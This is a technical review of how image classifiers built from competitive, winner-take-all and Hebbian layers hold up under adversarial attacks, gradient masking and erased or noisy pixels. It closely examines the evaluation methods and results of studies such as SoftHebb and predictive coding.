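AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, combines several attacks with fixed settings, so researchers don't have to tune it for each network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

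- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, with the usual classification loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on differences between the class scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, a score-based attack that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of evaluation research, in all but one case robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

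However, the same attack can be much weaker in one implementation than in another. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they came to the best result any tested attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, and advise researchers to check the code before relying on it.

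### When the gradient is useless

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. With better attacks, they broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

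They distinguish three causes. Some defences contain operations with no derivative, or with numerical errors that spoil it. Others behave randomly, so a single gradient is unreliable. Very deep computations can also make the gradient vanish or explode. The following results are warning signs:

- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker has strictly more information, so this suggests that the gradient is misleading.
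- **A single step beats many steps.** The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.**
- **A larger ε doesn't help the attack.** Every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one.
- **Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the change.** An unlimited attacker can turn the image into one from another class.

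Carlini and colleagues add that an attack hasn't converged if more iterations still improve it. Masking may or may not be the cause, but the reported accuracy is too high either way.

With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should exceed the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is possible only if the attack failed.

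The absence of warning signs doesn't prove that gradients are reliable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had shown none of the five signs that Athalye and colleagues list. In one test on adversarially trained networks at ε = 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

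### Why competition invites gradient masking

In a soft WTA layer with two units, the slope of the winner's output with respect to its own sum is

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial u_1} = \ln(b) \, y_1 (1 - y_1)$$

where $b$ is the softmax base. The table gives this slope when the sums are 0.9 and 0.6, and when they are equal.

| Competition | Winner's share at 0.9 and 0.6 | Slope at 0.9 and 0.6 | Slope at a tie |
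|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, base $e$ | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Softmax, base 1000 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.7 |
| Softmax, base $10^{12}$ | 0.9997 | 0.007 | 6.9 |
| Hard WTA (argmax) | 1 | 0 | Undefined |

Sharper competition makes the output more sensitive to tiny image changes near a tie, where the winner changes, and less sensitive elsewhere. Away from a tie, the gradient is almost zero, or exactly zero under hard WTA, so it doesn't reveal that a somewhat larger change to the image would produce a new winner.

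Soft competition doesn't always hide the gradient. Base 1000, which SoftHebb uses on MNIST, gives a steeper slope here than base $e$. With sums of 0.9 and 0.1, though, the slope for base 1000 drops to about 0.03, compared with 0.21 for base $e$.

A small gradient needn't stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, but the attack fails when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this failure in networks trained on images from voting. These networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and the paper attributes the zero gradients to the software's limited numerical precision. A very sharp softmax inside a network could also cause gradients to round to zero.

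Layers with many units have a further problem. If the example had a third unit with a sum of 0.5, then with base $10^{12}$ the runner-up at 0.6 would have about 16 times the third unit's share, and so about 16 times its influence on the winner's slope. If the winner and the runner-up both represent the digit 7 and the third unit represents a 1, the gradient may mostly reflect competition between the two units for 7, which wouldn't change the predicted digit.

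The k-WTA and local WTA functions pass on the winners' values, so their gradients aren't zero. But these gradients reflect only the current winners and leave out any unit that is about to replace one. Xiao and colleagues intended this effect as a defence.

### How attackers recover a useful direction

One remedy is to approximate the gradient. Athalye and colleagues compute the network's output normally, but when computing the gradient they replace the layer that lacks a useful one with a similar smooth function. For hard WTA, a softmax with a modest base is an obvious choice. With base $e$, the slope in the example becomes 0.24 instead of zero. The gradient's direction is only roughly right, so the attack often needs more iterations. The real layer must still be used to compute the output. In some of Athalye and colleagues' tests, using the smooth function for both the output and the gradient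 made the attack far weaker or useless.

Another remedy is averaging. If the network behaves randomly, as the local WTA networks of Alexos and colleagues do, the attacker runs it $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x, y)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x, y)$$

Here $r$ stands for the random choices made in one run. This works because the random errors tend to cancel out, leaving the direction that raises the loss on average.

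A k-WTA network is deterministic, but its output can jump after a tiny change to the image. An attacker can add noise to the image and average over many samples, as Tramèr and colleagues did with 20,000 samples per step. Averaging gradients doesn't help against the argmax form of hard WTA, because every gradient is zero. The query-based formula still works because it compares losses instead of gradients. If some of the noisy images produce a new winner and a higher loss, the attacker can use them to decide how to change the image.

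Someone still has to identify which part of the network interferes with the attack. AutoAttack's loss based on score differences can help when the final probabilities are too extreme, but it can't restore a gradient that a hidden WTA layer has set to zero. Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen published defences they studied, although nearly all of the original papers had already included attacks designed for their own defence. They concluded that such adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

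### Unfair comparisons

Even a strong attack can give a misleading comparison when the WTA network starts with a lower clean accuracy. If its accuracy falls from 60% to 42% while a backpropagated network's falls from 90% to 45%, the WTA network keeps a larger share of its correct answers but still classifies fewer attacked images correctly. The images it classified correctly before the attack may also have been mostly easy ones. Averaging over a range of ε doesn't remove the problem because the whole accuracy curve depends on where it starts, as Cinà and colleagues point out. It helps to report separate results for the images that both networks classified correctly before the attack.

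Attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in strength if two networks scale their inputs differently. Many networks subtract the average brightness from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. An attack with ε = 0.3 on the rescaled image changes the original pixels by only about 0.09. Competitive networks often scale each image to length 1 instead. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9, so ε = 0.03 after that scaling corresponds to roughly 0.27 on the original pixels. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) avoids the problem by attacking unscaled pixels with values from 0 to 1.

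The choice of baseline also matters. Durgule trained the same small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and attacked each version using 20-step PGD with three restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The ordinary version classified every attacked image incorrectly, so a network would need only one correct answer to beat it. The adversarially trained versions are much harder to beat, but only when the attack's perturbation limit (ε) is close to the one used in training. These results come from one small network and one kind of attack, and Durgule suggests AutoAttack as a further check.

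An ordinary network trained with backpropagation is still the right baseline for testing whether unsupervised competition changes robustness. Comparison with an adversarially trained network shows whether the change is large. Adversarial training is also relevant to the argument that competitive features are robust because they look tidier. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it made a supervised network's weights more localised and easier to interpret, so tidy features don't require competition or unlabelled learning.

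### What a convincing test must report

Carlini and colleagues warn that their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that researchers have to think about the particular defence. For WTA features, a convincing report would include at least the following:

- **Accuracy from ε = 0 to at least 0.5,** with ε measured on the original pixels and any rescaling of the input described.
- **The attack settings,** including the step size, iterations, restarts and software library, with evidence that doubling the iterations makes no difference.
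- **An attack designed for the competition,** with a smooth replacement for the WTA layer when calculating gradients, and averaging where the network is random or its output jumps.
- **AutoAttack, a query-based attack and a transfer attack from a close substitute.** An image should count as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the images, its robust accuracy is zero, not 50%.
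- **Results with the competition switched off at test time,** using the same learned weights, to separate the effect of the features from that of the activation function.
- **Two backpropagated baselines of the same size,** one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a comparable ε.
- **The code and trained weights,** so that other researchers can try to break the network.

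## Do the features hold up when pixels are noisy, erased or covered?

Competitive networks tolerate missing pixels fairly well. In two experiments, their accuracy fell faster once researchers switched off the inhibition between units. It is less clear that they do better than networks trained by backpropagation, since in one direct comparison a competitive network beat one such network and lost to another.

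The bibliographic record of Patel and Kozma's conference paper includes no abstract and no details of the network, the perturbations or the results. The title alone isn't evidence that the features are robust, so any evidence has to come from other experiments.

### Erasing ink from handwritten digits

In *Competition improves robustness against loss of information*, Kermani Kolankeh, Teichmann and Hamker (2015) compared four ways of learning features from MNIST without labels. They shrank the digits to 12 × 12 pixels and whitened them, which reduces the correlation between neighbouring pixels and produces both positive and negative values. Storing the two signs separately gave 288 inputs, and every method had 288 units. They trained a linear classifier on the features of intact digits.

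For the test, they set randomly chosen ink pixels to zero, from 5% to 60% of each digit's ink in steps of 5%. They call this occlusion and compare it to looking through a fence or dirty glasses, but the erased pixels were scattered over the whole digit. A solid patch can hide an entire stroke, so it would be a different and probably harder test.

The four methods differ in how the units affect one another while the network processes an image. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for features whose activations are statistically independent. Once it has learned them, each activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the units do not compete.

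Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds the image by adding up features that contain no negative values. If the active units together predict too much brightness somewhere, the method lowers the activations of the units responsible. Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues used a version that also fixes the sparseness of the activity at a chosen value between 0 (all units equally active) and 1 (a single active unit).

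Michael Spratling's predictive coding with biased competition also reconstructs the image, but it divides each input by its reconstruction, so inputs that the active units already account for have less influence. The fourth method, a Hebbian network, learns its input weights with a variant of Oja's rule. Its units also inhibit one another directly, and the inhibition grows between units that are often active together.

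None of these methods is a strict WTA layer, since several units can stay active at once. The table ranks them by accuracy on the damaged digits. The cosine measures how similar a method's activity is for the intact and damaged versions of a digit, and is 1 if the two activity patterns differ at most in overall strength.

| Method | Competition at test time | Rank | Sparseness | Cosine, 20% erased | Cosine, 40% erased |
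|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | Division by the reconstruction | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Hebbian network | Learned lateral inhibition | 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| NMF | Subtraction, fixed sparseness | 3 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| ICA | None | 4 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

No method had a clear lead on intact digits, but differences appeared as the digits lost ink. Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues give the accuracies only as curves, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps. To their credit, they report that the Hebbian network from their own laboratory finished second. NMF finished third, even though they gave it a small unfair advantage by choosing the best of four sparseness settings on the damaged test images.

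Sparseness doesn't explain the ranking, because predictive coding and NMF were equally sparse. The stability of the activity doesn't explain it either, because at 40% erasure those two methods had the same cosine, and the Hebbian network had a much better one than the top-ranked method. A readout can tolerate a large change in activity if the change doesn't make the digit look like another one.

ICA is a weaker baseline than it seems. It did no better than the raw pixels. A linear readout can undo an invertible linear transformation, so applying ICA first could hardly have helped. The difference between ICA and the other three methods therefore partly reflects the difference between linear and nonlinear processing.

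In a second, more informative test, Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues set the Hebbian network's lateral connections to zero, stopped predictive coding after the first of its 200 rounds, and retrained both readouts. Both networks then did worse on damaged digits than a classifier working from raw pixels. The weights from image to units hadn't changed, so in these networks good features weren't enough, and the competition had to be running at test time.

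This finding seems to conflict with the conclusion of Moraitis and colleagues, who credited SoftHebb's robustness to its learned representation and not to its activation function. The two findings concern different networks and different kinds of damage, so both may be right. The switch-off test is also limited because the weights developed with inhibition present and may simply suit a network that has it. A network trained without inhibition from the start would be a useful further control, though its units might all learn the same pattern.

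### How competition can make up for missing ink

A toy 7 has six pixels, three in the bar and three in the stem, all with brightness 1. One unit represents the 7 and another represents a 1, which is just the stem. Each unit's weighted sum is the average brightness of the pixels in its pattern. If one bar pixel is erased, the sum for the 7 drops to 5/6, or about 0.83, while the sum for the 1 stays at 1, so without competition the unit for the 1 responds more strongly to the damaged 7 than the unit for the 7 does.

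Predictive coding revises these values in rounds. Leaving out two small constants that keep the numbers away from zero, each round computes

$$e_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_k v_{ki}\, y_k}, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j \sum_i w_{ji}\, e_i$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $y_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $v_{ki}$ is the brightness that unit $k$ predicts for pixel $i$ when its activation is 1. In the example, $v_{ki}$ is 1 inside a unit's pattern and 0 outside it. The weight $w_{ji}$ is 1/6 for each pixel of the 7 and 1/3 for each pixel of the 1.

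The unit for the 7 starts with an activation of 0.83, and the unit for the 1 starts with an activation of 1. Together they predict a brightness of 1.83 for each stem pixel, but the real value is 1, so dividing the real value by the prediction gives 0.55. Only the unit for the 7 predicts the bar, at 0.83, so the same division gives 1.2 for the two surviving bar pixels. The new activations are 0.56 for the 7 and 0.55 for the 1, so the 7 is already narrowly ahead. After many more rounds, they settle at 0.67 and 0.33.

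The missing pixel is still missing, and the unit for the 7 is slightly less active than it was at the start. But the competing unit, for the 1, has lost its support from the stem pixels because the 7 explains them too, and the 1 can't explain the two remaining bar pixels.

The Hebbian network's lateral inhibition works more simply. Suppose two units each subtract half of the other's activation from their own sum. Sums of 0.5 and 0.4 settle at activations of 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves the weaker unit at half its sum. With sums of 0.5 and 0.2, the weaker unit drops to zero and the stronger one stays at 0.5. In the trained network, the strongest inhibition ran between units with similar features. These units mostly represented the same digit or, less often, digits that look alike, so the inhibition mainly suppressed redundant or confusing responses.

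However, equal inhibition between two units can only widen an existing lead. If the erased pixels have put the wrong unit ahead, it will stay ahead. Predictive coding uses the image again in every round and can reverse the order, as it did for the 7. Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues similarly suggest that predictive coding does slightly better when much of the ink is gone because it reduces an error computed over the whole image, whereas the Hebbian units depend on relationships between units learned in training.

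They also suggest that NMF did worse because it subtracts where predictive coding divides. The toy example doesn't support this, because without the sparseness constraint the subtractive rule settles at the same 0.67 and 0.33. The constraint is another possible cause, since it forces the same sparseness on every image and, as they point out, different digits may need different numbers of features.

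### A spiking network against two convolutional networks

The 2015 comparison included no network trained by backpropagation. Larisch, Teichmann and Hamker (2019) added two in *A Neural Spiking Approach Compared to Deep Feedforward Networks*. Their network had 324 excitatory and 81 inhibitory spiking neurons and learned by spike timing from 400,000 small patches of natural scenes. It was trained on no digits at this stage, so its features were edge detectors at various angles rather than digit prototypes.

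Training also adjusted the inhibitory connections. Each time an inhibitory neuron fired, its connection to an excitatory neuron grew stronger if that neuron's recent activity was above a set level, and weaker if it was below. Each time the excitatory neuron fired, the connection grew stronger in proportion to the inhibitory neuron's recent activity. Excitatory neurons that fired too much therefore received more inhibition.

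To classify a digit, Larisch and colleagues cut it into four overlapping patches of 18 × 18 pixels and counted each excitatory neuron's spikes for each patch. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting 1,296 counts per digit, using labeled, intact digits, and then erased ink pixels in steps of 5%, as in the earlier experiment.

The two networks used for comparison were convolutional: a version of LeNet 5, a classic design for reading digits, and VGG13, a shortened form of a much deeper network. Both learned from labelled, intact MNIST digits. The accuracies are averages over five trained networks.

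| Network | Accuracy on intact digits | Behaviour as pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 98.08% | Between LeNet 5 and VGG13 |
| Spiking network, inhibition off | 96.81% | Falls faster than with inhibition |
| LeNet 5 | 99.24% | Worse than the spiking network |
| LeNet 5, first layer only | 98.10% | Slightly better than the full LeNet 5 |
| LeNet 5, 18 × 18 filters | 98.77% | Better than with its usual 3 × 3 filters |
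| VGG13 | 99.41% | Better than the spiking network |
| VGG13, first layer only | 97.29% | Worse than the full VGG13 |
| VGG13, 18 × 18 filters | 99.32% | No significant change |

The spiking network scored more than a point below LeNet 5 on intact digits but above it when 25% of the ink was erased. VGG13, which has no inhibition between units, scored higher than the spiking network in both conditions.

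The result with inhibition off agrees with the 2015 experiment, although the two studies used different neurons, learning rules and training images. Inhibition helped edge detectors here and features shaped like whole digits in 2015, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on having digit prototypes. Some of the gap was already present on intact digits, where switching off inhibition raised the error rate from 1.92% to 3.19%. The two studies also share two researchers and a department, so the later one isn't an independent replication.

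Filter size may partly explain why the spiking network was more robust than LeNet 5. Erasing three pixels removes a third of a 3 × 3 filter's input, but only 3.7% of a 9 × 9 filter's. Each spiking neuron receives an 18 × 18 patch, and LeNet 5 became more robust when it had larger filters. But filter size can't fully explain the results, because VGG13, which has 3 × 3 filters, was the most robust of the three networks. Larisch and colleagues conclude that the size and structure of the filters matter as well as inhibition.

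LeNet 5 and VGG13 both begin with 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, but erasure affected these first layers differently when Larisch and colleagues tested them alone. The rest of the network must have influenced what the first layer learned. The robustness of backpropagated features therefore depends on the network, and outperforming one backpropagated network is weak evidence of an advantage over backpropagation in general.

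Both baselines learned only from intact digits. It would also have been easy to train them on partly erased ones, which would probably have made them harder to beat.

### Noise and other corruptions

Moraitis and colleagues report that SoftHebb lost less accuracy than a network trained with backpropagation when they added Gaussian noise to the images. *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks* provides evidence on colour photographs. Its method applies Hebbian updates to the most active neurons in a layer and anti-Hebbian updates to the rest. The neurons compete through divisive normalisation, which scales a neuron's activity down when others are active, and through a threshold that silences weak responses.

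A few strong activations should be harder to corrupt than many weak ones. Noise that adds 0.1 changes an activation of 1 by 10% but doubles an activation of 0.1. If the threshold is 0.2, the same noise doesn't activate a silent neuron.

On CIFAR-10, the network was substantially more robust to a range of corruptions than a conventionally trained baseline, although it had not seen noisy images in training. The paper calls these results preliminary. The network differed from the baseline in its learning rule, normalisation and threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how much the competition contributed.

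### Random damage and chosen damage

When one of the toy 7's six pixels is erased at random, the 7 wins under predictive coding whichever pixel is missing. Without the competition that predictive coding provides, it wins only if the missing pixel is one of the three in the stem.

With two pixels erased, the 7 still wins under predictive coding for 12 of the 15 possible pairs. In the other three pairs, both pixels lie in the bar, and the activations settle at 0.33 for the 7 and 0.67 for the 1. Accuracy would therefore be 80% if the pairs were erased at random, but an attacker who chose the pixels would bring it down to zero by erasing a pair from the bar every time.

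The two tests measure different quantities. For an image $x$ with label $y$, a classifier $f$ and a perturbation $\delta$, they are

$$\text{random: } \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \min_{\delta}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first is an average over all the permitted perturbations. The second is zero as soon as a single one of them succeeds.

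The average and the worst case can be much further apart for real images. An MNIST digit has roughly 150 ink pixels, and there are about $10^{44}$ ways to erase half of them. Larisch and colleagues tested one random erasure of each digit at each level, which is a sensible way to estimate the average but gives almost no information about the worst case.

Random noise largely cancels itself out, so a classifier can tolerate noise much larger in total than the smallest change that would cause an error, and this gap widens as the number of pixels grows. Suppose that near a given image the boundary between the right class and a wrong one is flat, at distance $d$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = d/3$ in every pixel carries the image across the boundary with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, or about 0.13%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 784 pixels of an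 MNIST image, this noise has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{784} \approx 9.3\,d$, about nine times the smallest change that would cause an error. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the factor is about 129.

A network that resists attack may still fail when pixels are missing. If it withstands every change of up to ε = 0.3 per pixel, it also withstands random noise within that limit. But erasing a white pixel changes its value by 1, which is well outside the limit.

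Researchers have to test features on both corrupted images and deliberate attacks. Teti's *LCANets* puts a competitive sparse coding layer at the front of a convolutional network. This layer describes an image using a few active elements of a learned dictionary. *LCANets* claims state-of-the-art robustness to corruptions and noise. It also tests the network against attacks made with full knowledge of the layer, and shows how the layer could add to the robustness gained from adversarial training.

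Spratling has since applied predictive coding, which did best in the 2015 comparison, to much larger networks. Gao and Spratling (2025), in *Filter competition results in more robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a convolutional layer in which each filter inhibits the others' responses to the features it represents. With these layers, standard classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, improved on eight robustness benchmarks. For ResNet50, the smallest of the three networks whose attack results they highlight, robust accuracy increased by 15.9% under FGSM attacks and 10.5% under PGD attacks. This isn't a replication of the MNIST experiments, because it tests ImageNet classifiers rather than features learned without labels.

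## Does unsupervised competition resist gradient attacks better than backpropagation?

Unsupervised competition resisted gradient attacks much better than backpropagation in the most direct comparison. Moraitis and colleagues found that halving the accuracy of their SoftHebb network took a perturbation four times as large as halving that of a backpropagated network of the same width. The evidence that competition caused this difference is weaker than the evidence that the difference exists.

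### SoftHebb against an ordinary network

SoftHebb and the baseline, an ordinary ReLU network trained by backpropagation, each had 2,000 hidden units. SoftHebb's hidden units learned from unlabelled images for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), and its linear readout then trained for another 100. Neither network had any defence against attacks.

Moraitis and colleagues expected SoftHebb to be harder to fool because it learns its features from the images alone, without error signals from the labels. In the Gaussian-noise test, SoftHebb kept much more of its accuracy than the baseline, even in very noisy images. They show this result as curves and give no accuracies in the text, so the size of the difference is less clear than which method did better.

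Prototypes of length 1 give the network some tolerance of noise. A typical MNIST image has a length of 9. If two units' prototypes have cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 with it, the gap between the units' responses is 0.1 after the network rescales the image to length 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel raises the image's length to about 12.3 before rescaling, which reduces the gap to 0.07. If the prototypes have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the noise typically moves that gap by 0.024, so the stronger unit nearly always stays ahead. Backpropagation on clean images doesn't particularly favor weights that average out noise this well.

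The attack was white-box PGD. On MNIST, the baseline's accuracy fell from 98.65% to about 50% at ε = 16/255, a change to the image that people hardly notice. SoftHebb started at 97.80% and fell by a similar amount only at ε = 64/255, where the change is plainly visible and the baseline's accuracy was zero. SoftHebb also started lower on Fashion-MNIST but overtook the baseline at very small values of ε, so its advantage isn't just a smaller drop from a lower starting point.

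Still, 50% accuracy at ε = 64/255 (about 0.25) is modest compared with networks built to resist attacks. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under a larger perturbation, ε = 0.3. The comparison is rough because that network was convolutional, and Moraitis and colleagues included no adversarially trained baseline. SoftHebb beats an undefended network but would probably lose to a defended one, though it doesn't require generating attacked images during training.

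### How strong was the attack?

Moraitis and colleagues ran PGD from the Foolbox software library for 200 iterations, with five random restarts. They chose the number of iterations by checking when more of them stopped helping, then searched for a good step size. They give the step size as

$$\frac{0.01}{0.3}\,\varepsilon \approx 0.33\,\varepsilon$$

but 0.01/0.3 is 0.033, so the printed value is ten times too large. The fraction is probably the correct part, since they say it is also Foolbox's default, and it matches the ratio that Mądry and colleagues used.

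The slip matters little for judging the attack, because either step size lets a pixel cross its whole permitted range well within the attack's 200 steps. Crossing takes about 60 steps at 0.033ε and about six at 0.33ε, though the larger steps are coarse. A more relevant worry is that Moraitis and colleagues describe separate tuning for the two datasets but not for the two networks, and settings that suit a ReLU network may not suit a softmax one.

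Moraitis and colleagues divide each image by its length before SoftHebb receives it, but they don't say whether ε applies before or after the division. The results make sense only if it applies before. Dividing a typical image by 9 reduces the value of white from 1 to about 0.11. If ε applied afterwards, an attacker with ε = 16/255, or about 0.063, could make every pixel the same grey and reduce any network to guessing. Yet the baseline still scored about 50% at that ε, and SoftHebb scored 50% at four times that ε.

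They don't say whether the baseline also received images of length 1. If it didn't, that is another difference between the networks, but probably a minor one, because dividing an image by its length shrinks the digit and the perturbation by the same factor.

Could SoftHebb's softmax have hidden the gradient? With 2,000 units, a base of 1000 is less sharp than it sounds. If the winner has a cosine of 0.8 with the image, all the other units have 0.4 and the biases are equal, the winner's share is only

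$$\frac{1000^{0.8}}{1000^{0.8} + 1999 \times 1000^{0.4}} \approx 0.008$$

The competition here is far from the saturation that makes gradients vanish. SoftHebb's accuracy also fell as ε grew, and the successful adversarial images looked like other digits, so PGD was evidently getting useful gradients.

Moraitis and colleagues report no black-box test, so their PGD results still need to be checked with a second kind of attack. A query-based attack, or a transfer attack from a closely matched copy, could have found adversarial images that PGD missed. At ε = 64/255, the two networks differ by about 50 percentage points in accuracy. A few more PGD restarts are unlikely to close a gap that wide, but misleading gradients could account for all of it.

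The SoftHebb team also trained a hard WTA version of the network, which had similar clean accuracy, but it reports attacks only on the soft version. Attacking the hard version would require a substitute gradient. A simple alternative would be to keep the weights learned by hard competition and classify with SoftHebb's softmax. If that network proved equally robust, soft competition during learning would not be what protects SoftHebb. All of these results come from the method's designers, so an outside attempt to break it would be stronger evidence than another similar test by the same team.

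### When the attack draws another digit

Moraitis and colleagues also claim that SoftHebb tends to deflect attacks, meaning that an attacker can change the network's answer only by making an image that really belongs to another class. The test is whether a person gives the altered image the same label as the network. If so, the attack has effectively failed, even though the usual scoring still counts the network's answer as an error.

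Their main example is a handwritten 4. The attack on SoftHebb gradually turns it into something like a 0, while the attack on the baseline leaves it still looking like a 4 at ε = 64/255, long after the network has stopped recognising it. They show similar transformations between items of clothing in Fashion-MNIST.

The toy digits from the section on missing pixels show how prototypes could produce this effect. When both prototypes are scaled to length 1, the prototype of the 7 has a weight of 0.41 on each of its six bar and stem pixels, and the prototype of the 1 has a weight of 0.58 on each of the three stem pixels. For an intact 7, the 7 unit's sum is 2.45 and the 1 unit's sum is 1.73.

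An attacker who wants the 1 to win can't brighten the stem, which is already white, and so has to darken the bar. The sums are equal when

$$2.45 - 1.22\,\varepsilon = 1.73$$

which gives ε ≈ 0.59. The bar has then faded to 41% of its brightness, and the image is well on its way to being a 1.

Now give the unit for the 1 an extra weight of 0.05 on each of 100 background pixels. Its response to the intact 7 doesn't change, because those pixels are black. But the attacker can now brighten the background as well:

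$$2.45 - 1.22\,\varepsilon = 1.73 + 5\,\varepsilon$$

The network's score for 1 matches its score for 7 at ε ≈ 0.12, when the bar still has 88% of its brightness and anyone would read the image as a 7. With the stray weights, a perturbation one-fifth as large is enough to fool the network.

SoftHebb's rule removes such weights. When pixel $i$ is black, the update becomes

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta \, y_j \, u_j \, w_{ij}$$

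so the weight shrinks towards zero. In backpropagation, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel. A weight on a pixel that is black in every training image therefore keeps its random starting value, unless the training also includes weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Some of SoftHebb's advantage could come from this shrinkage, which doesn't require competition or unlabelled learning. A baseline trained with weight decay would be a cheap way to find out how much. So would an attack that may not touch the border of the image.

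The evidence for deflection is a set of pictures. Moraitis and colleagues don't report asking people to label the attacked images, so we can't tell from the study what share of the successful attacks meet the definition. The values of ε also raise some doubt. At ε = 64/255, a white pixel keeps at least 75% of its brightness, and a black one can rise to 25% at most. The original white strokes are therefore at least three times as bright as anything the attacker draws on a black background. The grey edges of MNIST strokes leave some room for reshaping, but many people would probably still see the original 4 with a faint 0 over it.

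Moraitis and colleagues also call these images interpolations between classes, with ε controlling the balance. They compare the attacker and the network to a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another judges them. "Interpolation" seems the better description at moderate ε, since a blend of a 4 and a 0 isn't yet a 0. Still, the recognisable shapes produced by attacks on SoftHebb suggest that the gradient follows the prototypes. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022), members of the same team used a form of PGD to generate the pattern that most strongly activates a unit, so the procedure can reveal what a network has learned as well as fool it.

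### What the controls rule out

SoftHebb was more robust, to both noise and PGD, than all three of the controls that Moraitis and colleagues ran.

| Network | Hidden units | Activation | Clean accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | 100 | Softmax | 91.06% |
| K-means | 100 | ReLU | 90.61% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 100 | ReLU | 82.74% |
| SoftHebb | 2,000 | Softmax | 97.80% |
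| Backpropagation | 2,000 | Softmax | 94.38% |

The K-means and PCA results are evidence against the idea that any features learned without labels would be equally robust. K-means is the closer match to the small SoftHebb network, since it also learns averages of similar images and has almost the same clean accuracy.

However, the K-means network has a weakness as a control, because its ReLU appears to have no effect. ReLU changes only negative sums, and neither MNIST images nor their averages contain negative values, so every sum in the K-means layer is zero or positive. With a linear readout on top, the whole network is a linear classifier, unless the researchers subtracted the average brightness first, and they describe no such step. The network's clean accuracy is consistent with this, since *Activation Learning by Local Competitions* reports an error rate of 7.23% (92.77% accuracy) for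 a linear classifier working directly from the pixels. The comparison is therefore between SoftHebb's nonlinear layer and a linear network, and the nonlinearity could explain the result as easily as the weights could.

The lengths of the averages may explain why K-means did so badly with softmax. K-means assigns an image to the nearest average, whereas a unit's weighted sum also favours long weight vectors. Suppose an image of length 1 has a cosine of 0.60 with an average of length 0.9 and a cosine of 0.85 with an average of length 0.6. The weighted sums are 0.54 and 0.51, so the first unit wins, but the squared distances are 0.73 and 0.34, so the second average is much nearer. A sharp softmax would turn many small mistakes like this into large ones.

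A fairer control would rescale the K-means averages to length 1 and then use SoftHebb's softmax. According to the SoftHebb theory, the Hebbian weights should settle close to these rescaled averages. If the rescaled K-means network were just as robust, the robustness would be attributable to prototypes combined with softmax, and the Hebbian rule would be just one way of learning the prototypes.

PCA is the less useful of the two unlabelled controls. Oja's analysis of a single unit showed that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so ReLU discards an arbitrary half of each component's responses. With softmax, PCA reached only 28.55% accuracy. The ReLU version is still eight percentage points less accurate than SoftHebb before any attack, which makes its lower robustness hard to interpret.

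The backpropagated softmax network was also less robust than SoftHebb, so softmax alone is unlikely to explain the result. However, it performed poorly even on clean images. Its error rate on MNIST was 5.62%, against 2.20% for SoftHebb, and its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 75.90%. Training for 300 epochs didn't help.

Using the same formula for the activation also doesn't guarantee equally sharp competition. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as squaring the softmax base, because

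$$b^{2u} = \left(b^2\right)^u$$

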